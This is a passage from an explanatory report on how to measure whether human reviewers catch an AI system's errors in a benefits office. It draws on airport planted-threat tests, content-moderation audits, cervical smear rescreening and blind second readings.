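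The researchers then had 51 other screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The sample deliberately included extra missed images. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 24% of the images had visible artifacts, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these problems. They argue that TIP still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find.

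When the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had an artifact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when it projected the threat into a bag or suitcase. A cluttered bag has more places where a gun might plausibly be. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, but keeping some threats in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there. A benefits office could follow the same advice by planting most of its errors in files with several employers and many payslips, and a few in simpler files.

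One weakness of these ratings is that screeners rarely see a real bomb and may not know what one looks like on an X-ray. They could also be reacting to flaws they don't consciously notice. The benefits office, by contrast, has real AI errors to compare with. It could mix planted and real errors, ask experienced caseworkers to guess which are which, and rebuild the planted ones if the guesses are much better than chance.

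#### Whether the scores mean anything

Buser and colleagues tested whether TIP scores are consistent and whether they predict anything, using four years of data from one European airport. The data covered 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats, which the software added to 2.9% of bags. The researchers first measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance:

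reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting each screener's images into two random halves and checking how well the scores on the two halves matched. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a low score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the half-year. A reviewer in the benefits office with five planted errors a month would need 20 months to reach even 100.

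The scores became less reliable over the four years. As the average hit rate rose above 90%, most screeners scored near the maximum, so the differences between them shrank and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or may have come to recognize the images, and the study could not separate these two explanations.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. This makes sense for finding the weakest screeners, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know the catch rate. If the AI system's real errors are mostly easy to spot, a set of hard planted errors will separate strong reviewers from weak ones but underestimate everyone's catch rate. The benefits office could keep a representative set for estimating the catch rate and a harder one for comparing reviewers.

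The researchers then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, after adjusting for factors such as item type and test difficulty. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger study is the best evidence that planted threats measure a real skill.

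However, screeners did better on projected threats than in the covert tests, so TIP is more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating what share of real threats each will find. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a score of 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. Covert tests also use planted errors, though more realistic ones, and there are too few actual attackers to check either score against.

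The study also could not measure false alarms. The system recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained oversized liquids or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. The benefits office will have the same problem if its system doesn't distinguish rejections for a missing signature from rejections for a wrong award.

Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who only ever meets planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that no threat was projected. This concern applies to any organisation that gives instant feedback. For example, a benefits reviewer who rejects a recommendation and reads "this was not a test" might conclude that the recommendation was right. The message should include a reminder that the file still needs checking.

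### Why people miss rare errors

Airports also project threats to make them less rare. The best-known demonstration of the prevalence effect is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants in that experiment missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

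Professionals, like novices, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), found this effect in airport screeners doing an hour-long laboratory task. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no detectable difference between novices and professionals. Many professionals look for rare targets in their normal work. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

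The effect could arise because people become worse at telling targets from harmless objects (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion). Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people also searched less, looking at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer.

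When reviewers change their criterion for rejecting a recommendation, catches and false overrides rise or fall together. A benefits reviewer who has not seen a wrong recommendation for weeks may need a more glaring discrepancy before rejecting one, and will then miss more errors but also reject fewer correct files. This is another reason to score both, because if planting errors raises both rates, reviewers may only have become more suspicious, without getting better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones.

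The size of the effect is uncertain. In the meta-analysis, smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the eligible results because the original papers did not report enough data.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends to paperwork, since nearly all of this research involves searching images. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. Rarity can have the opposite effect in such tasks, leading people to include items they would previously have left out. Comparing a wage with a payslip is fairly similar to a visual search, while deciding whether two people are living as a couple is closer to sorting ambiguous items. Reviewers might therefore become too lenient about rare wage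 errors and too strict about rare household errors, but nobody seems to have tested this on benefits files.

### How planting changes what it measures

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, planting more should help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce this tendency to miss rare targets, known as the prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having people work in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

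Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets out, as TIP does. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, made participants better at finding the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms remained very rare.

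The improvement did not carry over to other targets. In a second experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, participants found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted more often. A benefits office that plants only wage errors may therefore get reviewers who are better at catching wage errors but no better at catching other kinds, which is the strongest reason to plant a variety of errors.

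A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit comes from people believing that targets are common, not from feedback alone. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every item strengthens the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from such feedback that they were right to see nothing, whereas they mostly learn from feedback on planted errors that there was something to find.

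These results are encouraging, but the extra displays added targets at a much higher rate than any office would use. A quarter of what the students saw contained a target, compared with a few percent at airports. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials, the equivalent of planted errors, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so a single reader might still do better with catch trials than without them.

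If planted errors make reviewers more vigilant, they also bias the audit's results. A reviewer in case B gets ten wrong recommendations among 500 files. Adding 15 files with planted errors, about the airport rate, makes 25 in 515 and raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to nearly 5%. If this makes the reviewer more careful, the audit will measure a higher catch rate than the reviewer had before it began, and the rate may fall again when it ends.

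The simplest remedy is to plant fewer errors. Five a month would raise the share of wrong recommendations to only 3%. It would also save time, since 15 extra files for each of the 40 reviewers, at 18 minutes a file, would take 180 hours a month, more than one full-time job. However, planting fewer errors helps little when the AI system is very accurate. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 files, even five planted errors a month make errors about 11 times as common as before.

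The other remedy is to compare planted errors with natural ones. The office could plant errors in the queues of 20 randomly chosen reviewers and leave the other 20 alone. It would then estimate what share of the AI system's own errors each group catches, by checking their overrides and a random sample of their approvals. If the first group catches 58% of natural errors and the second 50%, planting has probably made reviewers more careful, provided the samples are large enough to rule out chance. If the first group also catches 80% of the planted errors, the planted ones are too easy.

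The higher catch rate that comes with planted errors is less of a concern for an office that plans to plant them permanently, because its claimants actually get that rate. The planted errors then help protect claimants as well as test the reviewers. Airports are in this position because they never switch off the projected threats.

### Mock cases and known-answer questions

Forensic laboratories traditionally test their analysts with samples the analysts know are tests, which measures how well people work when they know someone is checking. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, also puts mock cases into the ordinary workload, with the same packaging and paperwork as real evidence. The laboratory knows the right answer because it made the evidence itself, for instance by preparing a blood sample with a known amount of alcohol.

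Houston can do this partly because separate staff receive evidence and pass it on, so analysts don't deal directly with whoever submitted the case. A benefits office could copy this by having the team that distributes files add the planted ones. If a supervisor hands them out, reviewers will soon learn to be careful with anything from the supervisor.

Companies that pay online workers to label images or text use a cheaper version of this method. They mix in questions whose answers they already know, and stop using workers who get too many wrong. Because many workers can answer the same questions, their scores are easier to compare than those of airport screeners, who each see different bags.

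Known-answer questions work best when the answer is beyond dispute, so they tend to be easy, which makes a bad score more informative. Someone who labels a photograph of a dog as a cat was probably not looking, while someone who gets the breed wrong may have tried hard. Likewise, missing several obvious errors, such as a payslip with another person's name on it, is strong evidence that a reviewer isn't reading the files. Catching them shows that the reviewer reads the files, but not that they could find a subtle error.

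### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real errors there are. Software testers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. They add known bugs to a program, let a team look for bugs, and count how many of each kind the team finds. If the team finds half of the planted bugs, it has presumably found about half of the real ones too:

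real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose the benefits office plants 100 errors in a month and reviewers catch 50 of them. They also catch 200 of the AI system's own errors. The estimate is then 400 real errors (200 × 100 ÷ 50), of which reviewers missed 200. This estimate distinguishes case B from cases A and C, which the override rate could not do.

The 200 have to be confirmed errors. If 98 of the month's 200 overrides were false, as in the earlier example, only 102 were real catches, and reviewers would catch about 26 of the 100 planted errors. The formula again gives about 400 with the 102 real catches, but it would give nearly 800 with all 200 overrides.

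The method assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch planted and real errors. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors but only 200 of 400 real ones, the office would estimate that there were 200 × 100 ÷ 80 = 250 real errors. It would conclude that reviewers had missed 50 wrong decisions when they had missed 200.

A competition that Ghanem describes illustrates how the error-seeding formula can give false reassurance. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched open-source software for flaws. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, along with 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The formula would put the total number of real flaws at 18 × 63 ÷ 54 = 21, leaving only three undiscovered. That estimate is hard to believe, because real flaws that have survived years of use are likely to be harder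 to find than newly planted ones.

We can expect this bias in human review because some files are difficult for both the AI system and the reviewer, for example when a payslip is badly scanned or a rule has an exception. The system's own errors will tend to be in those files. An auditor who plants errors in randomly chosen files will mostly choose easy ones, where the AI system would have been right and a reviewer can quickly spot the planted error.

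Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures the problem:

*ρ* = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on planted errors

A *ρ* of 1 means the planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones. In the example above, reviewers miss 50% of real errors and 20% of planted ones, so *ρ* is 2.5. Once the office knows *ρ*, it can correct the estimate by multiplying the planted miss rate by *ρ*. In the example, this gives a miss rate of 50% and an estimate of 400.

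To calculate *ρ*, the office needs to know how many real errors its reviewers miss, which is what it was trying to find out. It therefore has to check some real decisions by another method first. It could do this once, on a limited sample, and then use the ratio to interpret the results from planted errors in later months. Ghanem recommends calculating *ρ* separately for each type of error, and again whenever the AI model changes, since a new model may make mistakes unlike the old planted errors.

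## Re-reviewing a random sample of finished decisions

An auditor picks finished decisions at random and works through each file again to see whether the reviewer got it right. The sample contains only real cases, so the AI system's errors appear in it about as often as they do in practice. The results can also show whether reviewers catch planted errors more easily than real ones.

Companies that moderate online content call this quality sampling. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the industry's professional association, TSPA, describes large samples as expensive but the simplest way to get statistically rigorous data on decision quality.

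### From the file to the estimate

The office first has to preserve each file as the reviewer saw it, including the AI system's recommendation and explanation, the documents available at the time, and the rules then in force. Otherwise the auditor may blame a reviewer for ignoring a payslip that arrived a week after the decision.

Once the decisions are final, the auditor then draws approvals and overrides separately, because a single draw of 400 from the benefits office's 20,000 monthly decisions would contain only about four overrides. A computer should pick the files, since a supervisor might avoid the messy ones. If a sampled file is incomplete, the auditor should keep it and count it as unresolved, because replacing it with a tidier one would remove the kind of case where errors are likely.

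For each file, the auditor opens the payslips and works out the award, preferably before looking at the one the reviewer approved. The auditor records whether the decision was wrong and, separately, whether the reviewer could have known this from the file. TSPA makes a similar distinction, using the category "technical errors" for decisions that were correct on the available information but went wrong because of something else, such as a missing document.

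When the auditor and the reviewer disagree, a senior caseworker makes the final decision, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. The senior caseworker should also get some of the files they agree on, because a mistake they both make would otherwise count as a correct decision.

A 1974 paper on cervical smears, *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, sets out the arithmetic for turning such a sample into an estimate. In the terms of the benefits office:

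missed errors ≈ all approvals × wrong approvals in the sample ÷ approvals in the sample

catch rate ≈ real catches ÷ (real catches + missed errors)

Suppose case B is true, and the auditor re-reviews 400 of the month's 19,800 approvals and finds four wrong. The estimated number of missed errors is 19,800 × 4 ÷ 400 = 198. If all 200 overrides were real catches, the catch rate is 200 ÷ 398, or about 50%. If the sample of overrides shows that half were false, there were only 100 real catches, and the catch rate falls to about 34%.

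With only four errors found in the sample, the true number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500, which would put the catch rate between 28% and 79% even if every override was right. At 18 minutes a file, the audit took 120 hours. Planting errors gives more information per file because the auditor doesn't have to read through hundreds of correct decisions to find a few wrong ones.

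Re-review also finds errors late. The office can correct the four wrong awards, but the claimants have already lived with them for weeks, and roughly 194 other wrong awards from the same month remain undiscovered. Re-review helps the other claimants only if the office can find a cause behind the four errors and trace it through its other files.

The auditor may also confirm the earlier approval because both the AI system and a reviewer have already endorsed the answer. A person's endorsement alone may be enough to sway the auditor, since the Greek teachers left harsh grades too low even when they believed a colleague had proposed them.

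This can badly distort the result. Suppose case C is true, so reviewers miss 1,800 errors a month. If the auditor works the way they do and notices only a tenth of those errors, then even with a very large sample, the office would estimate 180 missed errors. It would believe it was in case B, with a catch rate of 53%, when the real rate is 10%.

### Weekly audits of content moderators

Social media companies have run large-scale audits of this kind for years. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) stated that the company reviewed a sample of its moderators' decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors too. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) drew on interviews with a dozen current and former employees to describe how this worked at a Phoenix office of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated posts for Facebook.

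One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them. A quality assurer, another Cognizant employee who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, re-reviewed the posts, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the assurer's decisions. These reviews produced an "accuracy" score, with a target of 95%. The Phoenix office usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. The target at Cognizant's Tampa office was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

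Moderators had to choose both the right action and the right reason. If Miguel removed a post that deserved removal but cited the wrong rule, he lost a point. TSPA lists wrong reasons separately from wrongful removals and from violations that moderators leave up. A benefits office should also list wrong reasons separately, because a wrong reason code may never affect a claimant whose award is correct, and a single score would not distinguish this error from a wrong award.

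With only 55 decisions audited, a third error takes a moderator below the 95% target, and Newton reports that moderators who missed the target risked losing their jobs. They therefore had good reason to dispute every error, which they called "getting the point back". Cognizant later made this harder by requiring an in-house policy expert to approve each appeal before the assurer saw it. Moderators who had lost too many points could appeal to Facebook, but Facebook did not always get through the backlog before Cognizant fired them.

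Some moderators tried intimidation instead. A former assurer told Newton that moderators had waited for him in the car park five or six times in a year to make him change a ruling, and that he began bringing a gun to work. A Facebook spokeswoman responded that the stories Newton had heard did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. A report by New York University's Stern business school also found that disputes with quality-control staff took up moderators' time and created bitterness. An office can reduce pressure on auditors by not telling reviewers who audited their files and by sending disputes to someone else.

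Disputes also bias the score upward, even when appeals are decided fairly. Moderators contest decisions that the assurer wrongly marked as errors, but have no reason to contest errors that the assurer overlooked.

#### Agreement and correctness

Miguel thought the score was "fake" because, as he told Newton, "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the assurer both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

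A moderator and an assurer who learn the job in the same building are likely to make the same mistakes. Three former moderators told Newton that when Facebook's rules did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, a Cognizant team leader made up a rule that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. An assurer who had heard the same rule would mark moderators who followed it as accurate. Facebook's second layer of checks could expose such a rule only if its staff happened to recheck a post decided under it.

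The opposite can happen too. Facebook issued new guidance almost daily, and six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated post appeared at the top of their feed. An assurer who had seen the newer post would count these as errors, although the moderators had done what they thought Facebook wanted. The preserved file should therefore include the guidance the reviewer saw as well as the evidence.

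An audit that checks decisions only against the office's rules can miss problems with the rules themselves. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in 2018, fans posted his 1972 nude centerfold on Instagram. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* reports that moderators removed the pictures because the rules required it. An audit against those rules would have found no mistake. Similarly, in the welfare scheme Robodebt, an auditor who checked debts only against the scheme's own instructions could have approved a debt based on averaged income, because the instructions called for averaging. Some of the adjudicators should therefore come from outside the office and work from the law, not the office's guidance.

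### What platforms disclose in Europe

Weekly accuracy scores are mostly private, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has not changed this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives platforms a template for their transparency reports, with fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. The largest platforms also have to report how many human moderators they have and which languages the moderators know, and describe their qualifications, training and support, but the template has no field for how often the moderators are wrong.

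Precision is the share of the items a system acted on that really broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it acted on, which makes it the system's own version of a catch rate. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025. Four of the eight platforms reported the following:

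| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for user content show that a system can be highly accurate and still miss almost all violations. A system with a recall of 0.15% catches only about one violation in 670. It can still be 98.9% accurate if only about 1% of the content breaks the rules, because it is right about nearly everything else. High accuracy could mislead the benefits office in the same way in case B, where 99% of approvals are correct although reviewers miss half of the AI system's errors. YouTube's recall for ads is so much higher that the company may have calculated the two figures differently, so the 0.15% is weak evidence of how much harmful content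 it leaves up.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates one of these numbers. Staff relabel a sample of the content that Meta acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and Meta reports the result as a 95% confidence interval. This is like auditing only the benefits office's overrides. It can find posts that Meta wrongly removed, but not violations that it left up. It also combines decisions made by people and software, so it can't show how accurate the human reviewers are.

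Meta once told the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

Many removals now involve no reviewer. TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content it dealt with in the second half of 2025 without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. In the first half of 2026, the automated share of removals was 94.1%. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. A person will probably look at most of these removals only if there is a later quality check or an appeal.

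Appeals suggest a much higher error rate than TikTok's figure, which implies that only 2.4% of its automated decisions were wrong. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. These numbers can both be right, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. TSPA warns about this bias but adds that appeals show which issues users care about most.

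An auditor also can't draw a random sample without a complete list of decisions. Platforms must send a record of each moderation action to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the totals in the platforms' reports. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the database had only 0.15 million. X labelled nearly all of its database records as involving no automation, although it supposedly made the decisions almost instantly. Before sampling, the benefits office should check its list of approvals against an independent count, such as the number of payments it made, and confirm that a person handled the files marked as reviewed.

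### The 10% rule for cervical smears

A cervical smear is a sample of cells on a slide, which a laboratory screener examines under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most smears are normal, so screeners, like benefits reviewers, approve most of the cases they see.

US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cases their screeners read as negative. A pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced screener must do the second reading before the laboratory reports the result, which avoids late discovery of errors for the women whose slides are sampled. The laboratory picks cases at random from its whole caseload but must also include some from women with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. Their slides are more likely to contain a missed abnormality, but including them means the laboratory has to weight the results to estimate its overall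 miss rate.

Critics of the rule say it covers too little. Suppose a screener reads 5,000 smears a year, 250 of them abnormal, and misses a fifth of those. She reports 4,800 smears as negative, and 50 of those reports are wrong. A random tenth of the negatives contains about five of the 50 errors. If the second reader also misses a fifth, the laboratory finds four errors, and 46 women still receive a false negative result.

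The sample is no better at identifying poor screeners. If a colleague with the same workload missed only a tenth of the abnormal smears, the second reader would find about two of her errors in a year, compared with four for the first screener. That difference could easily be chance, so the laboratory still couldn't tell which of them was missing twice as many.

In rapid rescreening, a second person spends about 60 seconds on each slide that the first screener judged negative or inadequate. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that by 1999 all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England used some version of this method. Experts had recommended it over rescreening 10% of negatives at normal speed because research showed it was as sensitive in preventing false negatives.

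Such a brief look can compete with full rescreening partly because it covers about five times as many slides per hour. At about five minutes a slide, fully rescreening 480 of the screener's negatives takes 40 hours and finds four errors. A one-minute look at all 4,800 takes 80 hours. In 80 hours, full rescreening would find about eight errors, so the quick method does better if it catches more than eight of the 50, or roughly one in six.

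Rapid rescreening still depends on what people can notice in a minute. The time spent on each slide varied between Welsh laboratories until the programme standardized the method. At least two laboratories mixed in slides with known abnormalities to test whether the quick check worked. A benefits office could likewise plant a few wrong approvals in its audit sample to see how many its auditors catch.

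In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, a Montreal laboratory reversed the order by having screeners spend 45 to 90 seconds on each slide before its full examination, so the full result couldn't influence the quick check. The laboratory did this for 51,792 routine smears over 16 months and used the results to measure each screener's sensitivity, or catch rate. Second readings of 10% of the smears would have produced only about 5,000 comparisons to divide among up to 15 screeners.

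This would be harder to copy in the benefits office. A three-minute second look at all 19,800 approvals would take 990 hours a month, more than six full-time jobs. It would probably catch a payslip with another person's name on it, but few errors that can be found only by applying a complicated rule.

#### Errors that are not on the slide

Rereading a slide can't find every wrong result. Macios and Nowakowski (2022), in *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, explain that a smear can be falsely negative because someone misread it or because the slide contains no abnormal cells. Only the first kind is the screener's fault. To detect both kinds, a hospital described in the 1974 paper tested a sample of women again three months after a negative result. The benefits office could similarly ask some claimants' employers for fresh wage records. This costs more than rereading the file,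 but it can expose errors that no reviewer could have found.

Audits that start from a bad outcome have to make the same distinction. When a woman is found to have a serious abnormality, US laboratories must re-examine her negative smears from the previous five years, if they still have them. An auditor who knows about the abnormality may see warning signs that were not visible at the time.

Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) guarded against this in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, an audit of Poland's screening programme. They collected negative slides from women who were diagnosed with cervical cancer within the next 42 months and added two other slides for each one. Three pathologists, each with 30 years of experience, then independently reread the whole set, and a verdict stood if at least two agreed.

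Even careful rereading gives widely varying results. The Spanish study *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports that reviewers in a double-blind review judged 27.1% of earlier negative smears from women with cervical cancer to be false negatives, while other published figures range from 15% to 65%. These percentages come from women who went on to develop cancer, so they are a poor guide to how often screeners misread smears in general, which an auditor would need a random sample to estimate.

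### Keeping track of errors found later

Some errors come to light without an audit, for example when a claimant complains or an employer's annual return contradicts an award. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies systematically log such discoveries in their own research, where AI systems now do much of the work. They note that there is little data on how often errors AI introduces escape human review.

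Under the proposal, a company would randomly select pieces of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an AI system monitored a training run. For each one, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, the kind of review and how much AI had helped. It would also describe any defects, rate their severity, and note whether someone found them during review, between review and use, or only once the work was in use.

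This would give the company an upper limit on its reviewers' catch rate. Suppose reviewers find 60 real defects in one month's output and other people later find 20 more. The reviewers caught at most 75% of the defects, and that figure will fall if more turn up. Recent months will look better than older ones because their defects have had less time to surface. To tell whether its reviewers are improving, the company should compare each month's output at the same age, say six months after approval.

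Chan and colleagues consider this one of the most laborious of the 14 measures they propose. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and "human review" might mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. Later checks may also be better at finding typical human mistakes than AI mistakes. Companies may be reluctant to share the results, which could reveal poor oversight.

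A benefits office that already records complaints and corrections can log errors discovered after a decision with little extra work, but the log will include only errors that somebody notices and has a reason to report. So, like appeals, it will contain few overpayments. An auditor who re-reviews a random sample will find those as well.

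## Comparing reviewers with second opinions given blind to the AI

When a reviewer approves a wrong award, the office cannot tell from planted errors or re-review whether the AI system's answer misled him or he would have made the same mistake without it. To find out, the office has to learn what people decide when they can't see that answer.

### What to hide

The auditor has to hide the AI system's recommendation, its explanation and the first reviewer's decision from the second reader. Blacking out only the recommended figure is not enough, because an explanation such as "income includes three months' wages from the bakery" shows the second reader which payslips to count. The first reviewer's decision has to be hidden because a second reader who learns of a rejection knows there is something to find, and one who sees an approved award has in effect seen the AI system's recommendation.

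Pre-filled forms and highlighted passages can also reveal the answer. In English breast screening, where two people read each woman's mammograms, the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second by showing only the word "Entered". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues point out in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021) that the second reader could still look it up in the paper notes, though few would have time.

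The auditor should also hide anything the office learned later. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study of old mammograms from women who turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they did not know about the later diagnosis, and in 75% when they did.

The blind reader doesn't see the AI system's output but otherwise needs the same documents, rules and time as the reviewer, and has to give the same kind of answer as the AI system, here a monthly award. The auditor should decide beforehand how close two awards must be to count as a match. A reviewer who approves an award of 412 might have arrived at 415 alone, and without some tolerance the auditor would attribute the difference to the AI system.

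### Two ways to get a blind opinion

The office can send a random sample of files to a separate blind reader while the ordinary review goes ahead. The EDPS describes this as the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people judge a case without knowing each other's decision. Using a separate reader doesn't delay anyone's benefit, but it means comparing different people. If the blind readers are the office's best caseworkers, they will avoid more of the AI system's mistakes because they are better at the job. The comparison is fairer if ordinary reviewers take turns as blind readers.

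The alternative is to withhold the AI system's answer from the reviewers themselves on randomly chosen files. If the benefits office did this for 5% of files, each reviewer would decide about 25 a month unaided. The same people would then work under the same quotas with and without the AI system. Some claimants would lose its help, but once the reviewer had recorded a judgement, the office could reveal the answer and let the reviewer revise it before the decision took effect. Reviewers will notice that the answer is missing, though, and the extra care they take may explain part of any difference in their decisions.

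*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of this second design at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrested person, the judge chose between release on a signature and cash bail. A risk-assessment formula recommended one or the other in every case, but the judge saw the recommendation in only about half the cases, chosen at random.

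The judge made the same choice as the formula in 69.9% of 943 cases without seeing its recommendation, and in 75.5% of 948 cases when shown it. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation, so the 75.5% alone could have made the formula seem more influential than it was. The 95% agreement in Spain's VioGén system would be far more informative if we also knew how often reviewers agreed with the system without seeing its recommendation.

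The small effect in Wisconsin is not unusual for courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Excess agreement and the effect on wrong cases

The Wisconsin figure of 5.6 points is an example of excess agreement, which is how much more often reviewers agree with the AI when they see its answer than blind readers do:

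excess agreement = agreement with the AI's answer in view − agreement when blind

Reviewers in the benefits office approve 99% of recommendations. If blind readers reach the same award as the AI system in 90% of files, excess agreement is 9 percentage points, or 1,800 of the month's 20,000 decisions. The office can calculate this without knowing the correct award in any file, but the figure therefore doesn't show whether the AI system's influence on those 1,800 decisions was good or bad.

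A second measure, the effect on wrong cases, is the same difference restricted to files where adjudication found the AI system wrong. If reviewers accept 50 of 100 wrong recommendations, and blind readers reach the same wrong award in 20, seeing the AI system's answer accounts for 30 points of the 50% miss rate. Reviewers would probably have made the other 20 errors without seeing it, because the files are hard or the rules are confusing, so telling them to be more sceptical of the software would prevent few of these errors.

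The blind readers may reach a different wrong award in some of the other 80 files, so the auditor should also record how often they reach the correct one.

Adjudicators need a random sample of the files where the blind reader and the AI system agree, as well as the files where they disagree. Adjudicating only the disagreements would save money, but it would leave out all 20 files where the two made the same mistake. If reviewers accepted 15 of those 20 and 35 of the other 80, the office would calculate a miss rate of 44% for reviewers and zero for blind readers. It would then estimate the AI system's effect at 44 percentage points instead of 30.

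Finding 100 wrong recommendations is also slow. With an AI error rate of 2%, it takes about 5,000 blind readings, or 1,500 hours. Planting errors is quicker. Reviewers get a file with a wrong recommendation, and blind readers get the same file with no recommendation. The result then applies only to errors like the planted ones.

### When it makes sense to defer to the AI

The main objection to using excess agreement as evidence of rubber-stamping is that a sensible person defers to a more accurate adviser. Someone who adds a long column of figures by hand and gets a different total from the calculator does nothing wrong by using the calculator's total.

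The office's 9 points could consist entirely of such cases. In case A, the AI system is wrong in 1% of files and reviewers catch every error. If blind readers match the system in only 90% of files, this is mostly because they make mistakes that it helps reviewers avoid. In case C, the system is wrong in 10% of files, so blind readers who are always right would also match it in 90%. Excess agreement is 9 points in both cases, but in case C it consists entirely of errors that reviewers let through.

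Combining the two measures separates the good influence from the bad. This is what happens in case B, where the AI system is wrong in 2% of files, if blind readers repeat a fifth of its errors:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files a month | 19,600 | 400 |
| Reviewers agree with the AI | 100% | 50% |
| Blind readers agree with the AI | 91.4% | 20% |
| Extra agreements when reviewers see its answer | 1,680 | 120 |

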